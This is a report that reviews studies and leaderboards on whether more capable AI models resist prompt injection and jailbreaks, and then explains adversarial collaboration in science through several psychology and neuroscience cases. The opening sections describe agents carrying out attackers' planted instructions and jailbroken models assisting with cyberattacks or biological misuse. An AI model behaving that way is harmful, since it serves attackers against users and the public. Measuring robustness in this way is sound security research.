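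The *INFUSE* correlation also has problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. The correlation also leaves out three models, including GPT-5, which is highly capable and had an above-average attack success rate of 26.3%.

The *INFUSE* table gives a different measure of capability, the number of ordinary tasks each of 18 models completed when not under attack, according to automatic tests. The correlation between this figure and attack success is about 0.03 when the AI judge decides whether an attack worked, but about 0.53 when automatic checks look for concrete damage, such as stolen files or altered credentials. By the second standard, the more capable agents tended to be easier to exploit. This is probably because carrying out an attacker's instructions takes skill, so weak agents may fall for an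 attack but fail to complete it.

Comparing models from the same company should help if differences between companies obscure the effect of capability. Dziemian and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. In the replay, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody had designed those attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so the improvement might be smaller against an attacker who adapted to that model.

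OpenAI's models do not follow this pattern. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against the small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% against the much more capable GPT-5, and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions as if they were part of its job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. VentureBeat compared developers' own safety documents and found that a robustness score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for a later model, which means that failures against attacks OpenAI already knew about rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%.

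Even models from the same company differ in more than capability. A developer may put more safety training into its flagship than into its small models, or change the training between generations. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

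### Tests of whole systems

The largest improvements appear in tests of complete products with all their safeguards. AISI reports that jailbreaking time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, a 40-fold difference in expert effort. This difference is striking but rough. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the comparison covers only two models. The team jailbroke the first with a public attack it already knew, but had to do new work to jailbreak the second.

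Davies's other comparisons are more informative about the cause. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Capability cannot explain this 30-fold difference, because the model was the same. Davies attributes it to companies concentrating their defences on a few dangerous subjects. Times also varied about tenfold between companies, from 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models.

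VentureBeat also reports that Anthropic tested a browser agent with and without additional safeguards, again keeping the model fixed. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without the safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. This 63-fold reduction is far larger than any difference researchers have linked to capability alone.

Such safeguards offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's parameters (its weights). Anyone can then run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. Davies has seen much less progress with these open-weight models. Whitehead (2026) reports that they also fared worst in a recent comparison of AI agents, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

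Several organisations began publishing regular comparisons in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July 2026 price comparison, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. All four were leading models at the time, so differences in capability are unlikely to explain much of the 240-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates.

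"Held up" applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

Gray Swan's tracker covers newer models. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include 54 models and report the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. The reports from mid-November 2026 give these figures:

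| Model | Developer | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The two OpenAI models are closer to each other than to Google's, which fits the view that the developer matters more than the individual model. In the November contest, OpenAI's slightly older GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest. The tracker's summary does not compare these results with capability scores, so it cannot by itself show whether more capable models are more robust.

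*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index for 56 models on 1 December and plotted it against the firm's measure of intelligence. The index is a poor test of the capability claim, though. Models score well by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and only one of the index's five parts specifically tests whether refusals survive common attacks. A model could therefore score well by judging ordinary requests sensibly and still be easy to jailbreak. The firm also tests commercial models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety filters. If the most capable models are mostly commercial, this difference alone could produce a link between intelligence and safety.

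Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking of AI agents two days later. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and tried each one five times on 15 open-weight models. The models complied 15% of the time on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The average rose to 28.8% when Arena counted a request as successful if any of the five tries worked. Nobody tried to trick the models, so these figures measure how often they comply with plain requests. That is a starting point for measuring robustness, because an attacker needs to do little to get help from a model that already complies 44% of the time without an attack.

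### What the evidence supports

The evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others, and each has a different gap.

| Claim | Best-supported answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Size alone has no reliable effect, and the result depends on the task | Howe and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters |
| Training | Larger models need fewer examples but more computing power | Most results come from classifiers, not from models that write answers |
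| Capability | There is probably a weak link among released models | No study separates capability from spending on defence |
| Race | At a fixed model size, attackers gain more from extra computing power, but the best-defended products have become much harder to break | Nobody has measured the growth in attackers' resources |

Interpretations differ most on whether the same defensive effort yields more robustness in a more capable model. The published comparisons cannot settle this because they either vary the safeguards on one model or compare many models with different safeguards. None of them applies the same safeguards to models of different capability.

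Experts who work on these attacks also differ about how far defence can go. In December 2025, after the team had spent two years breaking every model it tested, Davies thought the field was still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and co-wrote the study by Howe and colleagues, had similar doubts for years. A Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describes Gleave as pessimistic about defences against misuse "until recently".

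## How does an adversarial collaboration work, and does it change minds?

Scientists who disagree usually argue in print, through a critique, a reply and the critic's answer to the reply. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "angry science". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he complains that critics often caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. He proposed that opponents do research together instead.

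An early attempt, published in 1998, concerned regret. Kahneman thought people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, while Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that old people mostly regret what they failed to do. The three ran an experiment together, and by Kahneman's account everyone was wrong. A harder dispute followed, over errors in judging probabilities. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported the results and presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. A few months later they published an *Erratum* (2001), after Edwin Locke told them that he had already done something similar with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, in a dispute about goal setting.

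### The steps

Mellers and colleagues ended up with eight suggestions for future collaborators. Combined with later practice, they give roughly this procedure:

1. The opponents agree on what they dispute, including what their terms mean.
2. They choose an arbiter whom both sides trust.
3. Each side writes down its predictions, the results that would change its mind, and how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter keeps the record.
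4. They design a first study together. If they disagree about an unpublished result, they repeat that experiment as part of the study.
5. The arbiter takes charge of the data. Each side may then propose one further experiment.
6. They publish one article with everyone as an author. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length agreed in advance.

The opponents also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. People often think of good objections only after seeing a result they dislike, and further experiments let them test those objections. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone, so neither side can block an unwelcome result by withdrawing. Mellers and colleagues also recommend firm deadlines, because delay "is likely to breed discord", and suggest warning journal editors that requests for major revisions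 could cause impossible problems.

The third step is the one ordinary research most often lacks. In the earlier invented example, the optimist and the sceptic read the same table differently. This step would have made them say in advance which success rates counted.

### A worked case: the Linda problem

Participants in a well-known experiment read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared about discrimination as a student. Most then judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

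P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky thought people make this mistake, called the conjunction effect, because they judge by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a typical feminist bank teller than like a typical bank teller.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a persistent critic of their work, argued that such errors shrink or disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky replied that the error persisted when different people estimated each group, so that nobody could compare the two. Ralph Hertwig, a former student of Gigerenzer's, then objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is either one or the other, which is a larger group than bank tellers alone.

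Hertwig had evidence for this from an experiment in Munich, in which separate groups of 30 students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

Kahneman conceded that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that participants had misread it. To test their explanations against each other, he and Hertwig chose the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which both accepted as unambiguous. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with this phrase, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Both expected it to disappear if "who are" replaced "and are". Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

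The table shows the average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Each participant judged only one description. The error is present when the estimate for a combined description is reliably higher than the estimate for bank tellers.

| Description | Experiment 1: one other category to judge | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories |
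|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Combined with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, with about 108 students per group, the error appeared with all three phrases. Kahneman was right about "and are", and both men were wrong about "who are". But a second story, about a rebellious man called James, produced no error with any phrase. The team suspected that also asking participants to estimate the number of people in an unrelated category, such as high school teachers, had affected their answers.

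Hertwig used his extra experiment to remove the unrelated category. The error then disappeared with "and are" and "who are" but not with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman called this "a complete surprise". He used his own extra experiment to add five unrelated categories and have participants rank all six before estimating, and the error with "and are" came back.

The answer therefore depended on a detail that neither side had thought important. Robustness research may have similar details. In the earlier example with two invented models, which one looked more robust depended on the attack budget, and a team that tested only one budget would not have noticed this.

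Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that the unrelated categories made people compare, and that comparing made the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Hertwig pointed out that the five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while leaving the estimate for "and are" almost unchanged, so a researcher could produce or remove the error by choosing the categories. These estimates are only loosely comparable, because the participants in the second and third experiments came from different universities. Kahneman thought that comparing encouraged people to judge by resemblance, while a single question encouraged them to reason carefully. He admitted that he had arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and proposed a test. If he was right, distracting people while they answered the single question should bring the error back.

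In print, Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people do not rely on resemblance.

Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues) reported a preregistered replication. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The replication found the error for Linda but not for James, and it found no support for the explanation based on ambiguous wording. The later evidence favours Kahneman on the point that started the collaboration.

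### A preregistered case: eye movements and memory

Several studies had found that people remember more words if they first move their eyes from side to side for 30 seconds. *The Effect of Horizontal Eye Movements on Free Recall* (Matzke, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2015) describes a joint test of this effect by two believers and three sceptics, with a neutral referee. The sceptics had failed to find the effect in two small pilot studies. Before testing anyone, the two sides publicly registered an agreement on the design, predictions, analysis and rules for excluding participants.

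Participants studied a list of words and then made horizontal eye movements, vertical ones or none. The 73 people in the analysis recalled on average 10.9 words after horizontal movements, 13.0 after vertical movements and 15.3 after none. The believers had predicted that the horizontal group would recall the most words, but it recalled the fewest.

The team measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor:

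Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

They had agreed to test at least 20 people per group and to stop when the evidence was ten times as strong for one side as for the other. The final Bayes factors favoured no effect, at about 15 for horizontal movements compared with no movements and about 10 for horizontal compared with vertical movements.

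A Bayes factor also shows how far a reader's beliefs should move:

odds against the effect afterwards = odds against it beforehand × Bayes factor

Someone who was 90% sure of the effect should be about 38% sure after a Bayes factor of 15 against it. A believer should still think the effect more likely than not only if they started out more than about 94% sure or have some reason to discount the study.

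The believers said a single failed replication had not convinced them, though it had made them more cautious. They supported their position with an analysis of 18 statistically significant results from earlier studies. If researchers had produced these results only by trying different analyses until one worked, the p-values should cluster just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight of the 18 were below 0.01, which suggests at least some of the earlier effects were real.

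The study itself also had a weakness. The sceptics collected the data and knew which eye movements each participant had made, so they might have unintentionally influenced the results. Both sides mentioned it. A neutral team that did not know the conditions would have removed this risk.

The referee never had to settle a dispute, and concluded that one experiment could not overturn an opinion formed over many years.

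### A long programme: working memory

*How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes a collaboration over several years between three research groups with rival theories of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing something else. One group, led by Robert Logie in Edinburgh, believes remembering and thinking rely on separate systems. The other two, in Switzerland and Missouri, believe both activities compete for attention, but disagree about how.

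Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018) reported the collaboration's first four experiments in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*. Participants memorised a series of letters, checked simple sums for ten seconds and then recalled the letters. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of both tasks to each person's ability. All three groups had registered their predictions, including whether each effect would be small, medium or large. In the first experiment, laboratories in Britain and Switzerland each tested 32 people.

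People remembered fewer letters when they had to do sums in between, as the two attention theories predicted. But remembering letters had little or no effect on the sums, as Logie's theory predicted.

The alliances changed in a later study of adults aged 18 to 81. Doing both tasks at once reduced older people's performance more than younger people's, as only the Missouri group had predicted. But older people were just as good as younger ones at giving priority to one task, as the other two groups had predicted. Cowan and colleagues see these shifting alliances as an advantage of having more than two sides, because they make people think about the details of each theory. The robustness dispute could benefit in the same way, since someone who accepts the training claim but rejects the size claim would side with the optimists on one experiment and the sceptics on another.

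None of the groups gave up its theory. Each made small changes to account for the shared data, and their predictions became more alike. Cowan and colleagues suspect that any of the groups, working alone, would have presented the same results as stronger support for its own theory.

They also describe a mistake. The groups had to make many predictions under time pressure and did not always record which ones their theories depended on, so when a minor prediction failed, it was hard to say how much that mattered.

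### What participants say

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) carried out the first systematic survey of people who had tried the method. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects took part. Three of the 29 had been arbiters, and most of the rest had been adversaries.

One question was whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end. Ten people (about 34%) said yes, 7 (24%) said no, and 12 (41%) gave a more complicated answer. Some of those 12 said that each theory had evolved a bit, or that the study had shown when each side's intuition holds. One person objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Because the question covered both sides, the 34% is not the share of people who changed their own minds.

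Nobody said the results favoured the opponent. Participants who reported a change typically said both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues suggest this may be because people whose theories did well were more willing to answer, the collaborations rarely produced clear winners, or participants interpreted the evidence in their own favour.

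Participants were much more positive about the work itself. Most found it harder than an ordinary project, largely because agreeing on methods took so long, but most also rated the result above their other work, and none rated it lower. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, 18 eagerly and 9 with reservations. One said no, and one had retired and did not answer.

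These figures probably overstate the method's success. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, although the researchers knew of one collaboration that had broken down, with the two sides publishing separately. The 27 people willing to repeat the experience were 93% of the 29 who answered but only 31% of the 87 contacted. The true share among all 87 could be anywhere from 31% to 98%, depending on what the other 58 think. The 87 also do not include people whose projects collapsed before anyone heard of them. Tetlock and Clark had argued publicly for the method before running the survey.

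### Does it matter if nobody changes their mind?

"People don't change their minds," Kahneman says in the lecture. He came to this view partly through a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a way within minutes to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when she designed a test that his theory failed, and he joked that an unwelcome result seemed to add 15 points to a person's IQ.

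Kahneman's explanation is that people reason differently before and after seeing a result. Beforehand, they reason forwards from their theory and struggle to think of the extra assumption that would let it survive an unexpected outcome. Once they know the outcome, they can work backwards from it to that assumption, which is much easier, so they can go back on their commitments in good faith. He expected this even of researchers in a large collaboration on theories of consciousness who had signed a promise to take contrary results seriously.

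Taken literally, his remark is too strong. About a third of the survey's respondents reported some change, Hertwig and Kahneman each conceded a point, and the believers in the eye movement effect became more cautious. But people hardly ever give up a theory. Isch and colleagues know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

People who keep their views after an adversarial collaboration are not always being stubborn. In the Linda and working memory studies, every side was right about something, so nobody had good reason to give up their position. The eye movement study is better evidence for Kahneman's view, because its result was one-sided and the believers still didn't change their minds.

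Kahneman nevertheless thought the method was worth using. Researchers tend to choose experiments that are likely to support their own theory, often without realising it, and an opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to contradict it. In all three of his experimental collaborations, the results were messy and both sides had made wrong predictions. This disappointed him at first, but he came to see it as desirable because it exposed weaknesses that neither side would have looked for alone.

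The results can also persuade other people. Kahneman gives an example from outside adversarial collaboration. Psychologists had claimed that subtle cues change behaviour, for instance that people walk more slowly after being made to think about old age. Many of these findings later failed to replicate. According to Kahneman, the researchers behind them never conceded, but the field largely died out because graduate students no longer thought it wise to stake their careers on it. Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist who helped organise the consciousness collaboration, similarly says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists* that it is "not necessary, not even wanted" for a theory's proponents to change their minds.

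This is a reasonable defence, but researchers have hardly tested it. Participants in the survey rated the quality of their own studies, and nobody has compared joint studies with ordinary ones on the same question to see which persuade outsiders more. The argument is strongest where outsiders have decisions to make, as in the robustness dispute. Developers and governments have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and a trusted result could help them even if no optimist or sceptic changed their mind.

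Robustness researchers may also find it easier to change their minds. Cowan and colleagues think a single experiment can refute a specific hypothesis, while a broad theory contains so many connected ideas that its supporters can adjust one and keep the rest. The claim that robustness improves with scale is fairly specific once researchers fix the tasks, models and attacks. The idea that understanding makes a model harder to fool is much broader, and its supporters could keep it after many failed predictions.

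### Choosing opponents and arbiters

The survey participants' most common advice was to choose opponents carefully. They recommended people who are curious, respectful and willing to learn from each other. Cowan and colleagues add that opponents should state their views precisely enough to make clear predictions. They also warn that some disputes are too emotional for the two sides to work together. They recommend two to four laboratories, so that everyone has time to explain their views in person.

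Choosing agreeable opponents can leave out the firmest believers on each side, who can then dismiss the result as a compromise between moderates. Isch and colleagues also suspect that people who doubt their own theory will be especially reluctant to take part. In such cases, they suggest recruiting peripheral collaborators of the theory's main proponents so that the theory is still represented.

Opponents may also face pressure from their own side. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. Both had colleagues who did not want them to collaborate. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but their basic attitudes differed as much as before.

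A good arbiter needs the trust of both sides and the patience to keep busy people to their deadlines. Arbiters in the survey described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads. One analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring anyone. Junior researchers can do part of this job. In the working memory project, postdoctoral researchers helped break deadlocks because they were less committed to any one theory than their senior colleagues.

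### Organised programmes and disputes without experiments

Most adversarial collaborations have begun by chance, for example with a bet between colleagues or an invitation to a critic. Isch and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences could look for disputes and assemble the teams. The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference has done this since 2020 through its "generative adversarial collaborations". Researchers with opposing views propose a dispute to work on, discuss it at a public workshop and write a joint paper on how to make progress.

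Some disagreements are not about facts that an experiment could establish. For these, McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a procedure with an advocate who defends a theory and a critic who attacks it:

1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would change their views.
2. The critic builds the strongest version of the theory, with the advocate checking it for accuracy.
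3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate again checks for misunderstandings.
4. The advocate answers the objections using only ideas the theory's supporters have already published. They repeat the third and fourth steps as often as necessary.
5. Either the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument meets the objections, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revising.

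If the advocate can easily answer every objection, the collaboration has not yet succeeded, because it has produced nothing new. McQueen and Müller, a philosopher and a physicist, developed this procedure, in which a neutral mediator is optional, while criticising each other's theories. It has little track record beyond their own two projects.

Part of the robustness dispute is of this kind. Measuring the resources an attack takes can't show whether a defence must withstand any well-resourced attacker or only make attacks impractical for realistic attackers. An advocate and a critic could still work out which standard suits which decision, such as whether to release a model or how much to spend on protecting it.

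## Which scientific disputes were settled this way, and what made the difference?

### Three ways a dispute can end

A scientific dispute can end in concession, when one side says it was wrong. It can end in a joint claim, when both sides endorse a narrower statement than the ones they started with, such as that an effect exists only under certain conditions. Or it can end in closure, when people outside the collaboration stop treating the question as open.

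Each of these outcomes can occur without the others. In Kahneman's example of research on subtle cues, the field reached closure although nobody conceded. Two opponents can also agree on a joint claim that their colleagues ignore. In the robustness dispute, an optimist might concede by giving up the claim that robustness improves with size. A joint claim might be that larger models resist attacks better after safety training but not before it. Closure would mean that developers and governments planned their spending on safeguards as if they knew the answer.

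Opponents rarely concede fully, so joint claims and closure are the realistic goals. Collaborations on goal setting at work and on income and happiness produced joint claims. A far larger and more carefully planned collaboration on theories of consciousness did not produce any.

### Should people help to set their own goals?

In the 1980s, psychologists disagreed about whether employees work better towards a goal they helped to set. Gary Latham's experiments suggested that taking part made little difference to people's commitment or performance, while Miriam Erez's suggested that it made a substantial difference. The two resolved most of this disagreement in 1988 with Edwin Locke, a colleague both trusted, as mediator, according to Christopher Castille's retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.

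Latham and Erez each reviewed the other's studies. They then met with Locke and looked for differences in procedure that might explain the conflicting results. They began with five:

- Latham had presented the tasks as important, while Erez's tasks, such as simulated scheduling, seemed less so.
- Latham's participants had discussed their goals with one supervisor or experimenter, and Erez's in groups of five or six.
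- Latham's instructions were friendly and supportive, while Erez's were brief.
- Half of Erez's participants had set a goal of their own before they received another, and may have resented the change.
- Erez worked in Israel, where people may value group decisions more than in the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

Some of these explanations may not have occurred to either of them before they talked. Published articles often leave out such details, so a critic who relies only on the articles can miss the detail that matters.

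The difference in instructions turned out to be the important one. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part, told them who had commissioned the work and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters told them what score to reach and how many minutes they had. This matters because both researchers were measuring a difference:

effect of participation = result with a jointly set goal − result with an assigned goal

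Participation looks valuable if people assigned a goal do worse because the instruction was curt, but unnecessary if they do better because the goal came with a friendly explanation. The way the goal is assigned is therefore a moderator, the term researchers use for a factor that changes the size of the effect they are studying.

The two opponents designed the procedures together, and each took charge of two experiments run by research assistants. They concluded that assigned goals worked as well as jointly set ones if the person assigning them explained and promoted them, an approach they called "tell and sell". The other differences had little or no effect, or affected commitment but not performance.

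This joint claim explained why each side had found what it did. It also gave managers more useful advice than either original position, because a manager with no time to negotiate every target can still explain the targets. But the article ended with a separate comment from each author, and Castille writes that their disagreements "were not entirely resolved".

Castille credits the article with inspiring later adversarial collaborations, though Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman overlooked it at first.

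### Does happiness stop rising with income?

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a telephone survey of Americans, which asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt various emotions during much of the previous day. On average, people with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 were about as happy as people with higher incomes. The $75,000 figure was the midpoint of the survey's $60,000 to $90,000 income band.

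Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used smartphones to ask employed American adults how they felt at random moments, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness, above $80,000 as well as below it.

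Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) describe in *Income and emotional well-being* how they reconciled the two findings. They first agreed that both results were valid and that Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive. If both patterns were real, Killingsworth's 1.7 million reports from 33,391 people should contain both. The team guessed that happiness levels off only among an unhappy minority. After adjusting for inflation and matching the two studies' income bands, they predicted that it would level off at $100,000.

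They then ranked people by happiness within each income band. A person at the 15th percentile was happier than 15% of people with similar incomes. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at different percentiles.

| Place in the happiness ranking | Slope below $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th percentile | 1.75 | 0.52 |
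| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15%, happiness showed no detectable rise with income above $100,000. For people in the middle of the ranking, it kept rising at about the same rate. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which nobody on the team had expected.

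Killingsworth had missed this pattern because the average conceals it. If researchers divide people into equal groups by their happiness ranking, then:

slope of the average = average of the groups' slopes

Suppose the slopes of happiness against income for the least happy, middle and happiest thirds are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 at low incomes, and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 at high incomes. Both sets average 1.5, so a graph of average happiness would be a straight line, although only the middle third's happiness rises at a constant rate.

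Kahneman and Deaton had made a different mistake. Their questions were so easy to answer positively that people with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a test of mental ability so easy that only people with dementia do badly. Such a test can measure the severity of dementia but not how clever everyone else is. Likewise, the survey questions measured unhappiness well but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Kahneman and Deaton would have been right to write that unhappiness stops falling above a certain income.

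The evidence that happiness levels off among unhappy people is strong. The change in slope at the 15th percentile had a p-value of 0.0002, and the size of the affected group matched the earlier survey, in which 11% to 19% of people in the flat range gave unhappy answers. The faster rise among the happiest is less certain. Its p-value was 0.023, but the team tested five points in the ranking. If the tests were independent and nothing was going on, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 11%:

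1 − (1 − 0.023)⁵ ≈ 0.11

The procedure was also less strict than an ideal adversarial collaboration. Killingsworth analysed the data, with Mellers as a facilitator, and the explanation went through many versions. Deaton did not take part, and the authors warn in a note that readers should not assume he agrees. They also admit that they were lucky, since two studies with such different methods seldom match so closely.

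Still, this is as close to mutual concession as these collaborations get, because the article states what each side got wrong. The remaining effect is also small. Income accounted for less than 1% of the variation in happiness, and the median person with an income of $250,000 was about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the median person with an income of $15,000.

Fortune (2025) reported that the two researchers had joined forces "to finally answer" the question, and that for most people there is no limit, but the general issue is still open among researchers. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), a study of 33 European countries, disputes what it calls the common view that income mainly affects how people judge their lives rather than how they feel from day to day. It studied national economies rather than personal incomes, but it also attributes some earlier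 weak findings to crude measures of emotion.

### Which brain activity produces consciousness?

Scientists still take more than 20 theories of consciousness seriously, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). In 2018, Lucia Melloni and other scientists began planning a contest between two of these theories. They formed the Cogitate Consortium, which brought supporters of both together with neutral researchers.

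Supporters of integrated information theory define consciousness as a network's ability to influence itself, and measure it with a quantity called phi. They expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across many regions. They give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

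*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Its authors included the leaders of both camps, among them Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory. They had preregistered their predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome.

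*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols. Each image faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for a few target images, so the researchers could also study how the brain responded to images irrelevant to the task.

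The team recorded brain activity in three ways because each has a different weakness. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (120 people) locates activity well but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (102 people) is fast but less precise about location. Electrodes inside the skull (34 people with epilepsy) are fast and precise but cover only the areas where doctors placed them. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the two methods used on healthy volunteers, they refined the analysis on a third of the data before running it on the rest.

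| Question | Integrated information prediction | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back, and adding data from the front does not help | At the front as well | They could detect the type of image in both places, but its orientation reliably only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays visible? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout, while the front responded only when the image appeared |
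| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front and the back, briefly | The preregistered measure supported neither prediction |

The workspace theory's most serious failure was its prediction that the prefrontal cortex would respond when an image disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern. The equipment could detect such a pattern, since 10 electrodes elsewhere showed it, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same images appeared. A later exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode with a similar pattern, but it responded earlier than the theory predicted.

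For integrated information theory, the most serious failure was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. This evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's successes also support it less than they seem to. One was its prediction about where in the brain researchers could detect an image, which the consortium had classed as non-critical and which many other theories share. On the second question, the theory needed activity to last for only one feature of the image, so it passed even though information about orientation faded.

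Both camps kept their theories. Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim. They accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed, but suggested that there were too few electrodes or that they had specified the wrong frequency range. They also objected that the analysis had departed from the registered rules for choosing electrodes. The consortium relaxed one of those rules because it had little data from early visual areas, and reported that the stricter version gave similar results.

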